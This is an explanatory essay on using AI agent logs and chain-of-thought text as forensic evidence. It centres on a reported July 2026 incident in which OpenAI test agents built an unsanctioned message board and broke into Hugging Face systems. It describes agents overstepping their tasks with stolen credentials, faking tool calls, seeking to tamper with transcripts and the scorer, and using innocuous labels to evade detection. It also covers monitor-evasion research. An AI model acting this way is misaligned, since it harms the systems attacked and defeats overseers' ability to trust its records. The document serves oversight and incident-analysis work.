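# AI agent logs as evidence: separating reasoning records from action records, and records made during operation from those rebuilt after an incident

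## What an AI agent does and what records it leaves

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, letting it act on a computer, see the result and act again. People use agents to develop software, write research reports and buy things online. An agent can also damage the machine it runs on, leak private data or break into somebody else's system. After such an incident, investigators look for two kinds of record: the text the model wrote while it reasoned and the log the surrounding software kept of its actions. Outsiders rarely see either in full. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argued that investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools. They noted that public incident databases usually lack sensitive material, such as a model's reasoning, because reporting to them is voluntary.

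### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text in small units called tokens. By itself it cannot do anything else, such as open a file or send a message. The harness, which Ezell and colleagues call scaffolding, is the software that gives it those abilities. The harness builds the model's input, carries out the model's tool calls and usually writes the log. A tool call is a request in the model's output that names a tool the harness provides, such as a command line or web browser, and gives details such as which command to run or which page to fetch.

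Many current models write at some length before they answer or act, producing what is called reasoning text, or chain of thought. The commands they request usually run inside a container, or sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep mistakes and attacks from spreading. A transcript shows the reasoning text, tool calls and results from one run in order, so that someone can read them later.

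### One turn, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI. The agent's harness runs on the user's computer, while the model runs on OpenAI's servers. In Bolin's example, a user asks the agent to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

The harness first gathers general instructions for the model, tool definitions, a description of what the sandbox permits, the current folder and finally the user's request, and sends them to OpenAI. The server arranges these items into the prompt the model reads and adds a system message whose content it controls. The harness can therefore save what it sent, but only the provider can save exactly what the model received.

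Next the model generates its output on the provider's machines. In Bolin's example, the output has two items. One is a reasoning item, which consists of a short readable summary and a block of encrypted text. The other is a tool call, with its own identifier, for the harness to run `cat README.md`, which prints the file. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the interface never returns the reasoning text but does report how many tokens the reasoning took. A harness log can therefore show that the model reasoned at length before a command, and include a summary, without containing the reasoning text.

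The provider does not always have the reasoning text either. Some customers choose an option under which OpenAI retains none of their data. As Bolin explains, OpenAI then keeps the customer's decryption key but discards the rest. The customer may have stored the encrypted reasoning, but reading it later would also require OpenAI's key. For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* sets out a convention under which the serving software returns the raw reasoning by default. Whoever runs the model can then keep both reasoning and action records.

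The harness then runs the command and can log the call, the time, the output and any error. The operating system inside the container may also record details such as which process started and which files changed. If the command connects to the internet, its traffic crosses a network boundary, where a firewall or proxy can log the destination and the time. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 attack describes such a set-up, in which each test run had its own container and OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately. The service that receives the request can also log it, along with the account and network address it came from.

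Some tool calls take a different route. The sandbox in Codex covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Tools that a user connects from other servers have to enforce their own limits, and their operators hold any records the tools make. OpenAI also provides a web search tool that runs on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI both generates and carries out the call, without involving the user's container. An investigator therefore has to know which tools an agent had before deciding where to look for records.

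Last, the harness uses the identifier to match the output to the call, appends both to the input and sends the whole list back to the model. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a saved copy of the latest request is nearly a transcript. But when the conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in at once, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list, a step called compaction, and the original messages survive only if something else has stored them. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user without calling another tool. Bolin counts everything from the user's request to that message as one turn, which can contain hundreds of tool calls.

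| Where the record arises | What it can contain | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider's servers | The exact prompt, the full reasoning text, the tool calls as the model wrote them | The company that serves the model |
| Harness | The input it sent, tool calls, results, errors, times, and reasoning in whatever form the provider returned it | Whoever runs the agent: a user, an employer or a hosting company |
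| Container's operating system | Processes started, files created or changed | Whoever runs the container, for as long as it exists |
| Network | Destinations, times and volume of traffic | The operator of the network or proxy |
| Outside service | Requests that arrived, the accounts and addresses behind them, effects on its own systems | The service |

The container is a poor place to keep the only copy of anything, because it may last no longer than the run and the agent's own commands execute there. *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic's engineering post about its hosted agent service, gives an example of the first problem. The company's engineers originally put the harness, the sandbox and the session log in one container, and when a container failed, they lost the session. They also had trouble telling what had gone wrong, because a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a failed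 container all looked the same from outside.

In the later design, the harness runs outside the container and writes each event to an append-only log, in which existing entries are not changed. The log is separate from both the container and the harness. If the container fails, the harness treats it as a failed tool call. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. Anthropic made the change mainly for reliability and speed, but it also means that losing a container cannot destroy the harness log.

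### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation from one another and from the internet. Roughly 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board that they built inside an internal store of software packages. About 700 of these then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into parts of its production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI published its own report on the incident. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote a second report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*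 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They took no payment and spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

Different organizations held different layers of the record. OpenAI ran the model, the harness and the containers. Hugging Face saw what reached its own systems, which was enough to detect the intrusion and describe much of it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, drew on more than 17,000 recorded events, but Hugging Face still could not identify the model responsible. OpenAI made the connection four days later, when credentials its responders had found matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up one of OpenAI's hostnames.

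### Two distinctions

The model writes the reasoning text, and nothing in the basic loop checks that text against what happens next. The harness is ordinary software that adds a log entry when it sends a request, runs a command or receives a result. Tool calls are partly both kinds of record, because the model writes them and the harness logs them. Transcripts mix reasoning text and log entries line by line.

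The July attack illustrates what reasoning text can add. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later timeline in which Hugging Face, working from logs of actions, inferred that the agent had been trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had the raw reasoning text, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so they could trick it. A log that shows an agent copying a private dataset is compatible with both explanations. Whether the reasoning text should decide between them depends on how closely such text tracks what actually drives a model's behaviour.

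Records also differ in when they were made. A running process records events as they happen, whereas a reconstructed record is inferred afterwards from other traces. Hugging Face's timeline of about 17,600 actions is a reconstruction, although it is based on logs made during the attack.

One document can contain both records made during operation and records rebuilt afterward. The transcripts that OpenAI gave to Wijk and colleagues included the agents' tool calls but no times for individual actions, only an approximate start and end for each run. The investigators later estimated the times of the actions. In such a transcript, the wording of a command was recorded during the run, but the time beside it is an estimate and may be wrong even if the wording is accurate.

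Engineers also use "reconstruct" in a looser sense. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the session log as a list of every model call, tool call and result, from which a whole run can be reconstructed at any point. Here, reconstructing means reading back entries that the harness wrote during the run, without inferring anything, so the result is still a record made at the time.

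### Three properties of a log

An office visitors' book with printed page numbers and entries in ink is tamper-evident, which means that later changes can be detected, though not prevented. If somebody tears out a page or scratches out a name, the damage shows. But the receptionist never asks for identification, so a visitor can sign a false name. Such an entry lacks truth at capture, which is the match between an entry and what happened when somebody wrote it. Completeness is the share of relevant events that have an entry. The book falls short on this too, because staff who come up from the car park never pass the desk.

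An agent's log can fail in three ways, each of which can happen without the others. Somebody with access to the file can alter it after the run. The harness can accurately record a false result because something inside the container interfered with the command before its output came back. Or one logged command can start a script that performs a thousand more actions, while the harness records only what the script prints. Sealing the log against later changes helps with the first problem, but it doesn't correct false entries and may make them more convincing.

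Wijk and colleagues checked the July records for all three faults. They found no case in which an agent had successfully edited its stored transcript afterwards, though they could not rule it out. They found that agents had faked some tool calls as they ran, in about 7 percent of the transcripts. Completeness was the hardest to judge from the transcripts alone, since missing actions don't appear in them, so they used the agents' message board as a second record of the same events. They searched the transcripts for the actions that had posted a sample of the board's messages, and estimated that the transcripts held a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity there.

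## Whether reasoning text and harness logs can be separated

A company does not have to keep reasoning text and log entries together in one transcript. It could store the reasoning in one place and the actions in another, give different people access to each, and publish only one. A clean separation of that kind depends on four claims:

1. Different components produce the two records.
2. Different parties can store them.
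3. A person can read and understand either one without the other.
4. A company can disclose one while it withholds the other.

Storing a model's reasoning apart from the record of its actions lets a company protect sensitive information without hiding what the agent did. The reasoning may reveal how the developer trained the model, and a competitor with enough of that text could train another model to imitate it. The reasoning can also repeat whatever the model has just read, including a customer's private files. With separate records, an auditor can check whether an agent copied a database by looking for the query, the account behind it and the amount of data that left the network, without having to trust the model's own explanation. Hugging Face did roughly this in July, when it detected the intrusion and described much of it without seeing any of the reasoning.

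### Who produces each record

The harness writes the log, but the model writes both the reasoning and the tool calls that the harness logs, so the log and the reasoning have only partly separate origins. Over a long run, the log fills up with code, search queries and messages that the model composed.

Some of those messages explain an agent's plans about as well as its reasoning does. During the July attack, an agent that had been a key coordinator of earlier projects on the message board hoped that Hugging Face's network might connect to the machines that ran its test targets. Wijk and colleagues reprint the message in which it told other agents to map the routes out of the network. It gave its goal as finding shared credentials or a way to reset the targets, and conceded that the two systems were probably separate. Posting to the board took a tool call, so the message counts as action.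 Releasing the agent's tool calls without its reasoning would therefore still have revealed its motive and its doubt.

The division between reasoning, reply and tool call depends partly on format. A model produces a stream of tokens, and software sorts the stream into parts. The sorting can go wrong. *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, warns that Claude Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call as plain text when the developer has turned reasoning off. A harness that runs only properly marked calls would not run it, so the log would contain a command with no matching action. Anthropic is also testing a setting that returns the short progress notes some models write between tool calls. These notes arrive in the same kind of block as reasoning summaries, so a later reader has to know the setting to tell them apart.

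Tool results shape what the model thinks next. On 11 July, an agent called MARB051 read on the message board that another agent had reproduced a way to extract files from Hugging Face's servers. MARB051 reasoned that this mattered more than its current project, so it switched to the new work, posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organize the effort. Its reasoning makes little sense without the post, which the log records as a tool result.

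Settings determine how much of its earlier reasoning a model can see when it picks its next action. By default, OpenAI left out reasoning from earlier turns on models released before GPT-5.6, and it includes whatever is available on GPT-5.6 models. Developers can change this. If a conversation moves to a model from a different family, OpenAI's server drops the old reasoning regardless of the setting. The request saved by the harness may still contain the dropped reasoning in encrypted form, so an investigator who finds it there can't assume that the model read it. Each response from OpenAI includes a field showing which setting was actually applied, but a harness that logs only messages and tool calls doesn't save that field.

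Compaction causes a worse problem. A harness can ask OpenAI's servers to shorten a long history, and the servers return an item with encrypted content. OpenAI also sends a notice when the model produces a new summary, but the notice contains none of the summary. From then on, the agent acts on a text that the deployer, meaning whoever runs the agent, cannot read. Suppose a user told an agent at the start never to touch the production database, and the agent deleted it an hour after compaction. The deployer's log would show the instruction and the deletion, but not whether the summary included the instruction.

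A log with no reasoning before a harmful command is poor evidence that the model acted without thinking. If a developer switches Claude's reasoning on or off in the middle of a turn, Anthropic's server disables reasoning for that request without reporting an error. The server may also remove reasoning that would give the conversation an invalid structure. On its usual setting, Claude sometimes skips reasoning because a request is simple.

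### Who can store each record

When a business runs agents on another company's commercial model, the two companies normally end up with different records. Instead of its models' reasoning text, OpenAI returns at most a summary, sometimes with an encrypted block like the one in Bolin's example. According to OpenAI, it now includes that block by default when it isn't storing the response, either because the developer turned storage off or the customer has a zero-retention arrangement. At one time, developers could not get the encrypted block for responses that OpenAI did store. In *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a June 2025 post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that such requests returned an error and complained that this made it impossible to resume conversations after 30 days. OpenAI may have changed this since.

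Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning in thinking blocks. Each has a field for readable text and a signature, which is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The readable text is always a summary written by a different model, and the model that did the reasoning does not receive it. Anthropic cites preventing misuse as a reason for summarizing. On its newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, the readable field is empty unless the developer asks for the summary. *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* describes such a case. To inspect the reasoning, McCanna opened the session files that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had saved to disk, and found a 600-character signature and no text.

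The harness has to send these blocks back unmodified whenever it returns a tool result. Anthropic's server then decrypts the signature and puts the original reasoning into the next prompt. The server ignores any text added to the empty readable field. So the agent works from the encrypted copy. The log may also contain a description of the reasoning for human readers, but the deployer has no original to compare it with.

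What an old log contains depends on the model behind it. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), written for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as returning its full reasoning and the Claude 4 models as returning summaries. Even when Claude returned full reasoning, Anthropic encrypted some or all of a reasoning block if its safety systems flagged it, according to a 2025 version of the company's documentation. Those could easily be the passages that matter most to somebody investigating harm. Summaries also differ between models. Up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the first few lines are more detailed than the rest, whereas Claude Mythos Preview condenses everything from the first token.

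A deployer cannot reliably make up for missing reasoning text by telling the model to write its reasoning into its reply. Several current Claude models may refuse such requests, and Anthropic has a refusal category for them, "reasoning_extraction". The deployer can, however, roughly estimate how much text is missing. Anthropic bills for the full reasoning even when it returns none of it, so the estimate is the difference between the output tokens billed and the output in the log.

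The provider's record can also be incomplete, because the provider receives a tool result only if the harness sends it back with the next request. If somebody stops the run while a command is executing, the provider has the call but not its result. A harness may also block a command, ask the user for permission first, or shorten a long output before returning it. So even when the provider's record shows a result for every call, it contains only what the customer's software sent.

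In July, OpenAI both served the model and ran the agents, so it could give outside investigators transcripts with raw reasoning and actions together. If a customer had been running the agents, the customer could not have produced such transcripts, and OpenAI could have done so only from whatever it had retained. The encrypted blocks help somewhat, because they protect the provider's secrets without requiring it to store the customer's data. But an investigator can use them only if the deployer kept them and the provider agrees to decrypt them, which the design does not require it to do.

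### Reading one record without the other

One of the smaller episodes in the July attack shows how much a reader can learn from an action record. An agent used stolen credentials to open a pull request, which is a proposal to change a project's code, against a private Hugging Face code repository. The people in charge of a project can accept or reject a pull request. On many projects, though, opening one also starts an automated system, known as continuous integration or CI, that runs the proposed code as a test, so a pull request can do damage even if nobody accepts it. The agent marked this one as a draft. Wijk and colleagues quote its title as "Draft: CI diagnostics", the message attached to the code change as "isolated diagnostics", and the description as "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge".

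Somebody who saw only those labels would probably have moved on, because engineers often open temporary drafts to test things and "do not merge" reads like an ordinary precaution. Yet the labels are part of the action record, because the agent did submit them. This weakens the argument that an auditor can check an action log without trusting the model. The auditor has to disregard the agent's descriptions of its own work and look at the credentials it used, where they came from, and what the submitted code would do. Here, those facts would probably be enough to show that the pull request was malicious.

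They are not enough to show why the agent chose the labels. Wijk and colleagues wrote that the labels seemed chosen to evade detection by looking innocuous, but they quoted none of the agent's reasoning about this. The inference is fair, especially since they found another malicious file with the commit message "standalone metadata test". But the agent might have been trying to fool Hugging Face's staff or its automated scanners, or it might have reused the kind of label that test changes usually carry. Telling these apart would require reasoning text in which the agent wrote about its choice.

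A reader with both records can still misjudge an incident. Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents to go through the transcripts, and the one that wrote up the pull request did not say explicitly that the act was malicious and deceptive. Another agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first write-up may have overstated the concern, since the agent under investigation had approval from other agents on the board and, as far as it knew, may also have had the repository owner's approval. The investigators found no evidence that either analysis was deliberately misleading, but they did find that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model doing the analysis, often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. That seems a good argument for reading the action records first, because a reviewer who already knows that the credentials were stolen is harder to persuade that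 the agent acted acceptably.

Reasoning alone misleads in the opposite direction, because agents consider many things they never do. Some agents had taken over a sandbox that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud company, and one of them realized that the sandbox gave access to email credentials. It considered politely emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but worried that this might count as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system). It asked the other agents on the board for consent or a veto, and one vetoed the idea. The first agent then reasoned that it should not send the email, and it seems not to have sent it.

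Someone who read only the opening lines of that reasoning would see a plan to approach a real researcher through a hacked account. The action log shows a request and a veto on the message board, and no email. Provided the log is complete, it is better evidence than the reasoning of whether anyone received an email. But it contains signs of restraint only because the agent asked for permission on the message board, where the request was recorded. If the agent had dropped the idea privately, the log would contain no trace of it.

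A firm decision in the reasoning also doesn't prove that the agent acted on it. An agent called KAM1196A had promised to try to take down its own test target, an experiment that would almost certainly have made it fail its task but from which the other agents might have learned something. It tried to put this off, another agent pressed it, and its reasoning concluded with "We'll honor". Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that KAM1196A went ahead. They had added the story after leaving OpenAI's premises, and the AI agent that compiled it had not made clear whether it had checked that the attempt took place.

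The agents' clipped shorthand makes their reasoning even harder to read on its own. The investigators found snippets difficult to interpret without a lot of surrounding context. For instance, "poisoned" meant that an agent had seen the answer to its task in a way that it expected the scoring program to penalize. An agent that wrote "Sacrifice rational" was agreeing to end its run early so that the others could learn how the scoring program worked, but a reader would need the earlier messages to know that.

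Some questions, though, can be answered only from the reasoning. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that thought about warning a human about the hacking and found between three and six, none of which tried to. One observed that there was no user to notify, and another decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. In an action log, these agents look the same as those that never considered warning anyone.

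The July evidence also complicates the idea that actions are the more trustworthy record. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, and at least 20 percent of them showed a clear interest in tampering with those transcripts. They focused on the record of their actions, so an auditor in this incident who trusted the actions and ignored the reasoning would have been relying on the record that the agents were trying to falsify. A search found no evidence that agents planned to manipulate their own reasoning to fool the scorer, although a scorer with the full transcript would have seen the reasoning too. Wijk and colleagues were not sure why. One possibility they raise is that the models may have been unconcerned about who reads their reasoning because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. Whether the reasoning text reflects a model's real reasons is a separate question,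 and agents that expected an audit of their reasoning might behave differently.

### Releasing one record and withholding the other

OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues read more than a thousand transcripts on its premises, including the reasoning, and attested that it had not redacted them. Their private report to OpenAI contained over 100 raw snippets of reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property. The investigators quoted the thirty they considered most important and paraphrased others. They put paraphrases in curly braces, with angle brackets inside where they were unsure what the original meant. They neither quoted nor paraphrased one snippet, in which an agent considered whether a new way of faking tool calls could get past the scorer. They understood it too poorly to paraphrase it without suggesting more precision than they had.

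The same report reproduces dozens of the agents' board messages almost word for word, along with commands they ran and the labels on the pull request. So a company can publish a detailed account of actions while withholding most of the reasoning. But OpenAI redacted sensitive details from both records. It removed some details about actions on grounds of intellectual property, including how often containers reset and how large some agents' budgets were. The published paraphrases of reasoning also have gaps where an agent had mentioned a Hugging Face account or an outside company's service. Withholding the reasoning alone would therefore not have protected all the sensitive material.

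Outsiders can't easily judge OpenAI's reason. A hundred short excerpts would be of little use for training a competing model. They might still reveal something about how an unreleased model reasons, and OpenAI did redact information about how it had trained and used the research model behind most of the attack. But capping the number of raw snippets is an imprecise way to protect particular secrets, because the cap applies regardless of what the snippets contain.

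Readers mainly lose the ability to check a paraphrase against its original. In one paraphrased snippet, an agent considered loading code by a different method because that would be "less suspicious". Wijk and colleagues list this among their strongest examples of agents trying to avoid detection by humans. They add in a footnote that one of their analysis agents disagreed, because it took "suspicious" to refer to a web service rejecting malicious-looking addresses, not to a person. Readers of the public report cannot judge which interpretation is right because they have neither the original sentence nor its context.

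The paraphrases may also make an agent sound more deliberate than it was. The raw snippets are fragmentary and full of jargon, whereas the paraphrases are mostly complete sentences in ordinary English and are much easier to follow.

Some of the report's figures rest on text that the public cannot see either. An analysis agent looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and classified 97 of them as interested in the scorer. The investigators did not have time to inspect the classifications in detail. An outside researcher would need the transcripts to redo them, because the investigators chose the thirty raw snippets for importance and not as a representative sample.

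Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the redactions they describe, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also disclose that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings. This candour is a reason to trust them, but readers still have to rely on that trust because they cannot check the investigators' interpretation against the evidence.

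The investigators had a milder version of the same problem once they no longer had the transcripts in front of them. They acknowledge that they lost track of which agent wrote one of the snippets they published, and that it may have come from a related project. Without the run the snippet belonged to, nobody could look up what the agent did next.

### How far the four claims hold

The claim that the two records can be stored separately holds almost completely, since OpenAI and Anthropic already withhold the full reasoning from the businesses that run agents on their models. Separate disclosure is the next strongest claim. A company can release actions without reasoning, but the actions will still reveal some of the agents' motives, and outsiders will be unable to check claims about the others. The claim that different components produce the two records is about half true. It holds for times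 and results, but not for anything the model wrote in a tool call. The claim that the records can be read separately is the weakest of the four. An action log can often show what an agent did, as long as the reader discounts the agent's own labels, but it gives little evidence of why. Reasoning text alone can show that an agent considered an act, but hardly ever that it carried the act out.

Separate storage therefore does little harm if somebody can later rejoin the records. For that to be possible, each piece of reasoning has to be stored before an incident with the identifiers of its run and of the tool call that followed it. The deployer also has to save encrypted blocks that look useless at the time.

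## What reasoning text is evidence of

During the July attack, one agent acknowledged in its reasoning that exploiting outside infrastructure went beyond its task. It decided to continue anyway, on the grounds "task impossible, peers doing it". An investigator could use that passage to support three claims. The weakest is that the model wrote these words at this point in the run. A stronger claim is that the agent meant to continue the attack. The strongest is that the agent continued because its task was impossible and its peers had joined in, so it might have stopped if either had been untrue.

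A provider can establish who or what wrote the reasoning text by keeping good logs. Logs alone cannot show whether the text describes the model's plan or whether the reasoning caused its actions, because both depend on how the model's reasoning relates to what it does. Cause is harder to establish than plan because it requires knowing what would have happened in other circumstances, which a transcript does not record.

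### Authorship

To show that a model wrote a passage, an investigator needs the raw text and its place in the run. A summary shows only how a second model described the reasoning. Raw text that an engineer can read in a web console may never reach the harness log. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while they run, Google's cloud platform displays a model's full thinking in its console but returns only a cryptographically signed block to a customer's software.

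The order of entries matters because a reason written after an action can look like a plan if someone places it before the action. Wijk and colleagues found an apparent case of tampering that seemed to predate the agents' message board. They suspected the transcript was out of order, their time estimate was far off, or the case wasn't tampering at all.

### Experiments with planted hints

To test whether reasoning text reports what caused an answer, researchers supply a cause themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a well-known 2025 study by Anthropic researchers, found that models often used a hint without mentioning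 it in their reasoning. Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer, and many took such omissions as a sign that the text was unfaithful.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes that inference. Its experiments used hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by a random option the model had not chosen, and counted only the cases in which the model switched to that option. The paper argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the hint might lead a model to look harder at the professor's option and find real reasons for it. Those reasons could have produced the answer even if the text never mentions the hint. A model may also mention a hint that had no influence on it, so searching for the hint's wording can mislead in that case too. The experiments used small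 models, with three to eight billion parameters, so they are better evidence that such cases are possible than of how common they are in the models companies now use as agents.

An investigator can't rule out an influence on an agent's action just because the reasoning text omits it. Suppose a log shows that an agent read another agent's message urging it to use a stolen password, and that it used the password a minute later. Even if the reasoning mentions only the agent's own task, the message may still have influenced the action.

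Researchers have also edited the reasoning directly. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews experiments that cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it. If a model gives the same answer after somebody removes half its reasoning, it probably didn't need that half. The paper also describes a study that found three reasoning models (QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1) substantially more faithful than models not trained to reason. But that study used one set of exam questions and tested only hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with people.

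Faithfulness also varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning, so an investigator cannot apply a model's score from one of these experiments to an incident. A hint experiment also involves only one question with a few possible answers, while many of the July transcripts ran to millions of tokens.

### How much the text reveals about behaviour

Researchers use the term "monitorability" for whether someone reading a model's reasoning can work out what the model did. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper whose authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommended more work on monitoring models this way but warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced a set of tests, which the company later used on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

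In these tests, one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. Some questions are about a planted influence, as in the hint experiments. Others are about method, such as which steps the model took on a maths problem that only certain theorems can solve, or about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. The monitor sees the reasoning alone, the actions and outputs alone, or everything. OpenAI's score, called g-mean², is the share of true cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor that flags every case scores zero.

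OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitors with access to the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only the actions. This is the best general evidence that reasoning text adds information to an action log, but the advantage depends on the kind of misconduct. OpenAI found that many highly destructive actions were incriminating enough without any reasoning. Reasoning helps more when the actions could be an honest mistake, as when a model does poor work that may or may not be deliberate.

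Astra's reasoning revealed less than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths. Much of the difference arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing or nothing at all. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, the gap narrowed but persisted in some tests. In one of these, on health questions, a planted influence shifted the pattern of Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra's final answers, however, acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did, so an investigator would have been wrong to assume that the reasoning was more candid than the reply.

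Another coding test required the model to work within a constraint. Sol tended to write that it was bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code restructuring. OpenAI doesn't regard this as necessarily deliberate. Even if the model didn't intend to mislead, an innocent description makes the workaround harder for someone reading the transcript later to recognize.

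OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, that monitorability had decreased. Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it wrote there. It could sometimes escape detection when OpenAI instructed it to try. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated-looking text. OpenAI also cautioned that the findings came largely from tests in which Astra was told to evade monitoring. It noted that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol.

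Those reassurances are limited. Astra's reasoning was also shorter and less informative in tests where nobody asked it to hide anything, and a model that misbehaves less often may still leave worse evidence when it does.

OpenAI measured how well models can control their reasoning text by giving them harmless instructions about how to write it, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time and Sol 16.1 percent. One reason to trust reasoning text was that models could not easily shape it. That reason is weaker for Astra, although following such an instruction isn't deception.

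Companies other than OpenAI have also reported difficulties. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) reviewed what the leading developers had published. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, though it considered the reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Davies and Bearman proposed five indicators that developers should report and found that none of the three companies reported all five. Most of the published results come from the companies' own private tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat or compare.

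### What made the agent act

A monitor can correctly identify a model's behaviour without identifying its cause. OpenAI looked for cases in which a model behaved well because it thought somebody was grading it. Another model read the reasoning and judged whether awareness of oversight had led to the behaviour, but OpenAI conceded that this judgement was "necessarily not causal".

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, obtained stronger evidence by changing the instructions. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation. When the instructions did not say whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. In a subset of runs that AISI considered more likely to produce such attacks, Astra's reasoning discussed the limits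 of the task every time, yet Astra still often exceeded them. A single transcript could show that Astra had considered its limits, but measuring the effect of a clearer instruction required comparing the two sets of runs.

Astra also frequently wondered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. AISI could not tell how much these suspicions influenced its actions. In earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated before they went beyond their assignments. If an agent writes that a target is probably fake and then attacks it, a reader can't tell from the order of the entries whether the belief led to the attack or the agent would have attacked anyway.

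### Reasoning that never becomes text

Every language model does some of its work outside text. To produce each token, it passes numbers through a series of layers, and nobody can read those numbers as sentences. Writing out its reasoning lets the model record intermediate results and use them in later steps. A model that can work out more between tokens needs to write down less.

Researchers have built experimental models that reason through many steps in this internal form, some bypassing text entirely. According to Davies and Bearman, no company has confirmed using such a design in a leading commercial model. Press reports described OpenAI's Astra as a looped transformer, a model that runs some of its layers more than once before producing a token, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Several safety experts quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more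 efficient AI architecture* (2026) were less concerned about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, tried to calm such fears in a statement reproduced in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* He said Astra's depth of computation, roughly the number of steps it must perform one after another, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In a technical commentary on the reports, Raschka argued that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress visible reasoning. A model that makes more passes through its layers may need fewer written steps, but so may a larger model.

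The evidence is firmer about what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. When OpenAI prevented it from producing reasoning text, it could still complete far more tasks than earlier models, including tasks where it had to answer immediately with a number and so could not move its reasoning into the reply. AISI's results suggested that the length of task Astra could manage without reasoning text might have grown about tenfold.

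*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a forum post, describes an informal test along the same lines. Its author gave models short programs that repeatedly changed the values of variables, asked for the final value, and checked that they had used no reasoning tokens. Astra succeeded half the time on programs about four times as long as those on which Sol did, and seven times as long as those on which GPT-4 did. The author found this surprising given Pachocki's statement but didn't claim that it proved anything about the architecture. Astra can evidently do more unwritten reasoning than its predecessors, but it's still unclear why.

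OpenAI does not plan to let customers turn off Astra's reasoning entirely, but Astra sometimes produces none anyway. A complete transcript would then show a tool result followed directly by the next command, and better logging could not fill that gap. A reasoning-token count of zero would at least show that the provider had not withheld any text.

### The July transcripts

None of these measurements applies directly to the July attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model, which Wijk and colleagues could not query and which OpenAI has since deactivated. The researchers had the model's reasoning text but could not test how faithful it was.

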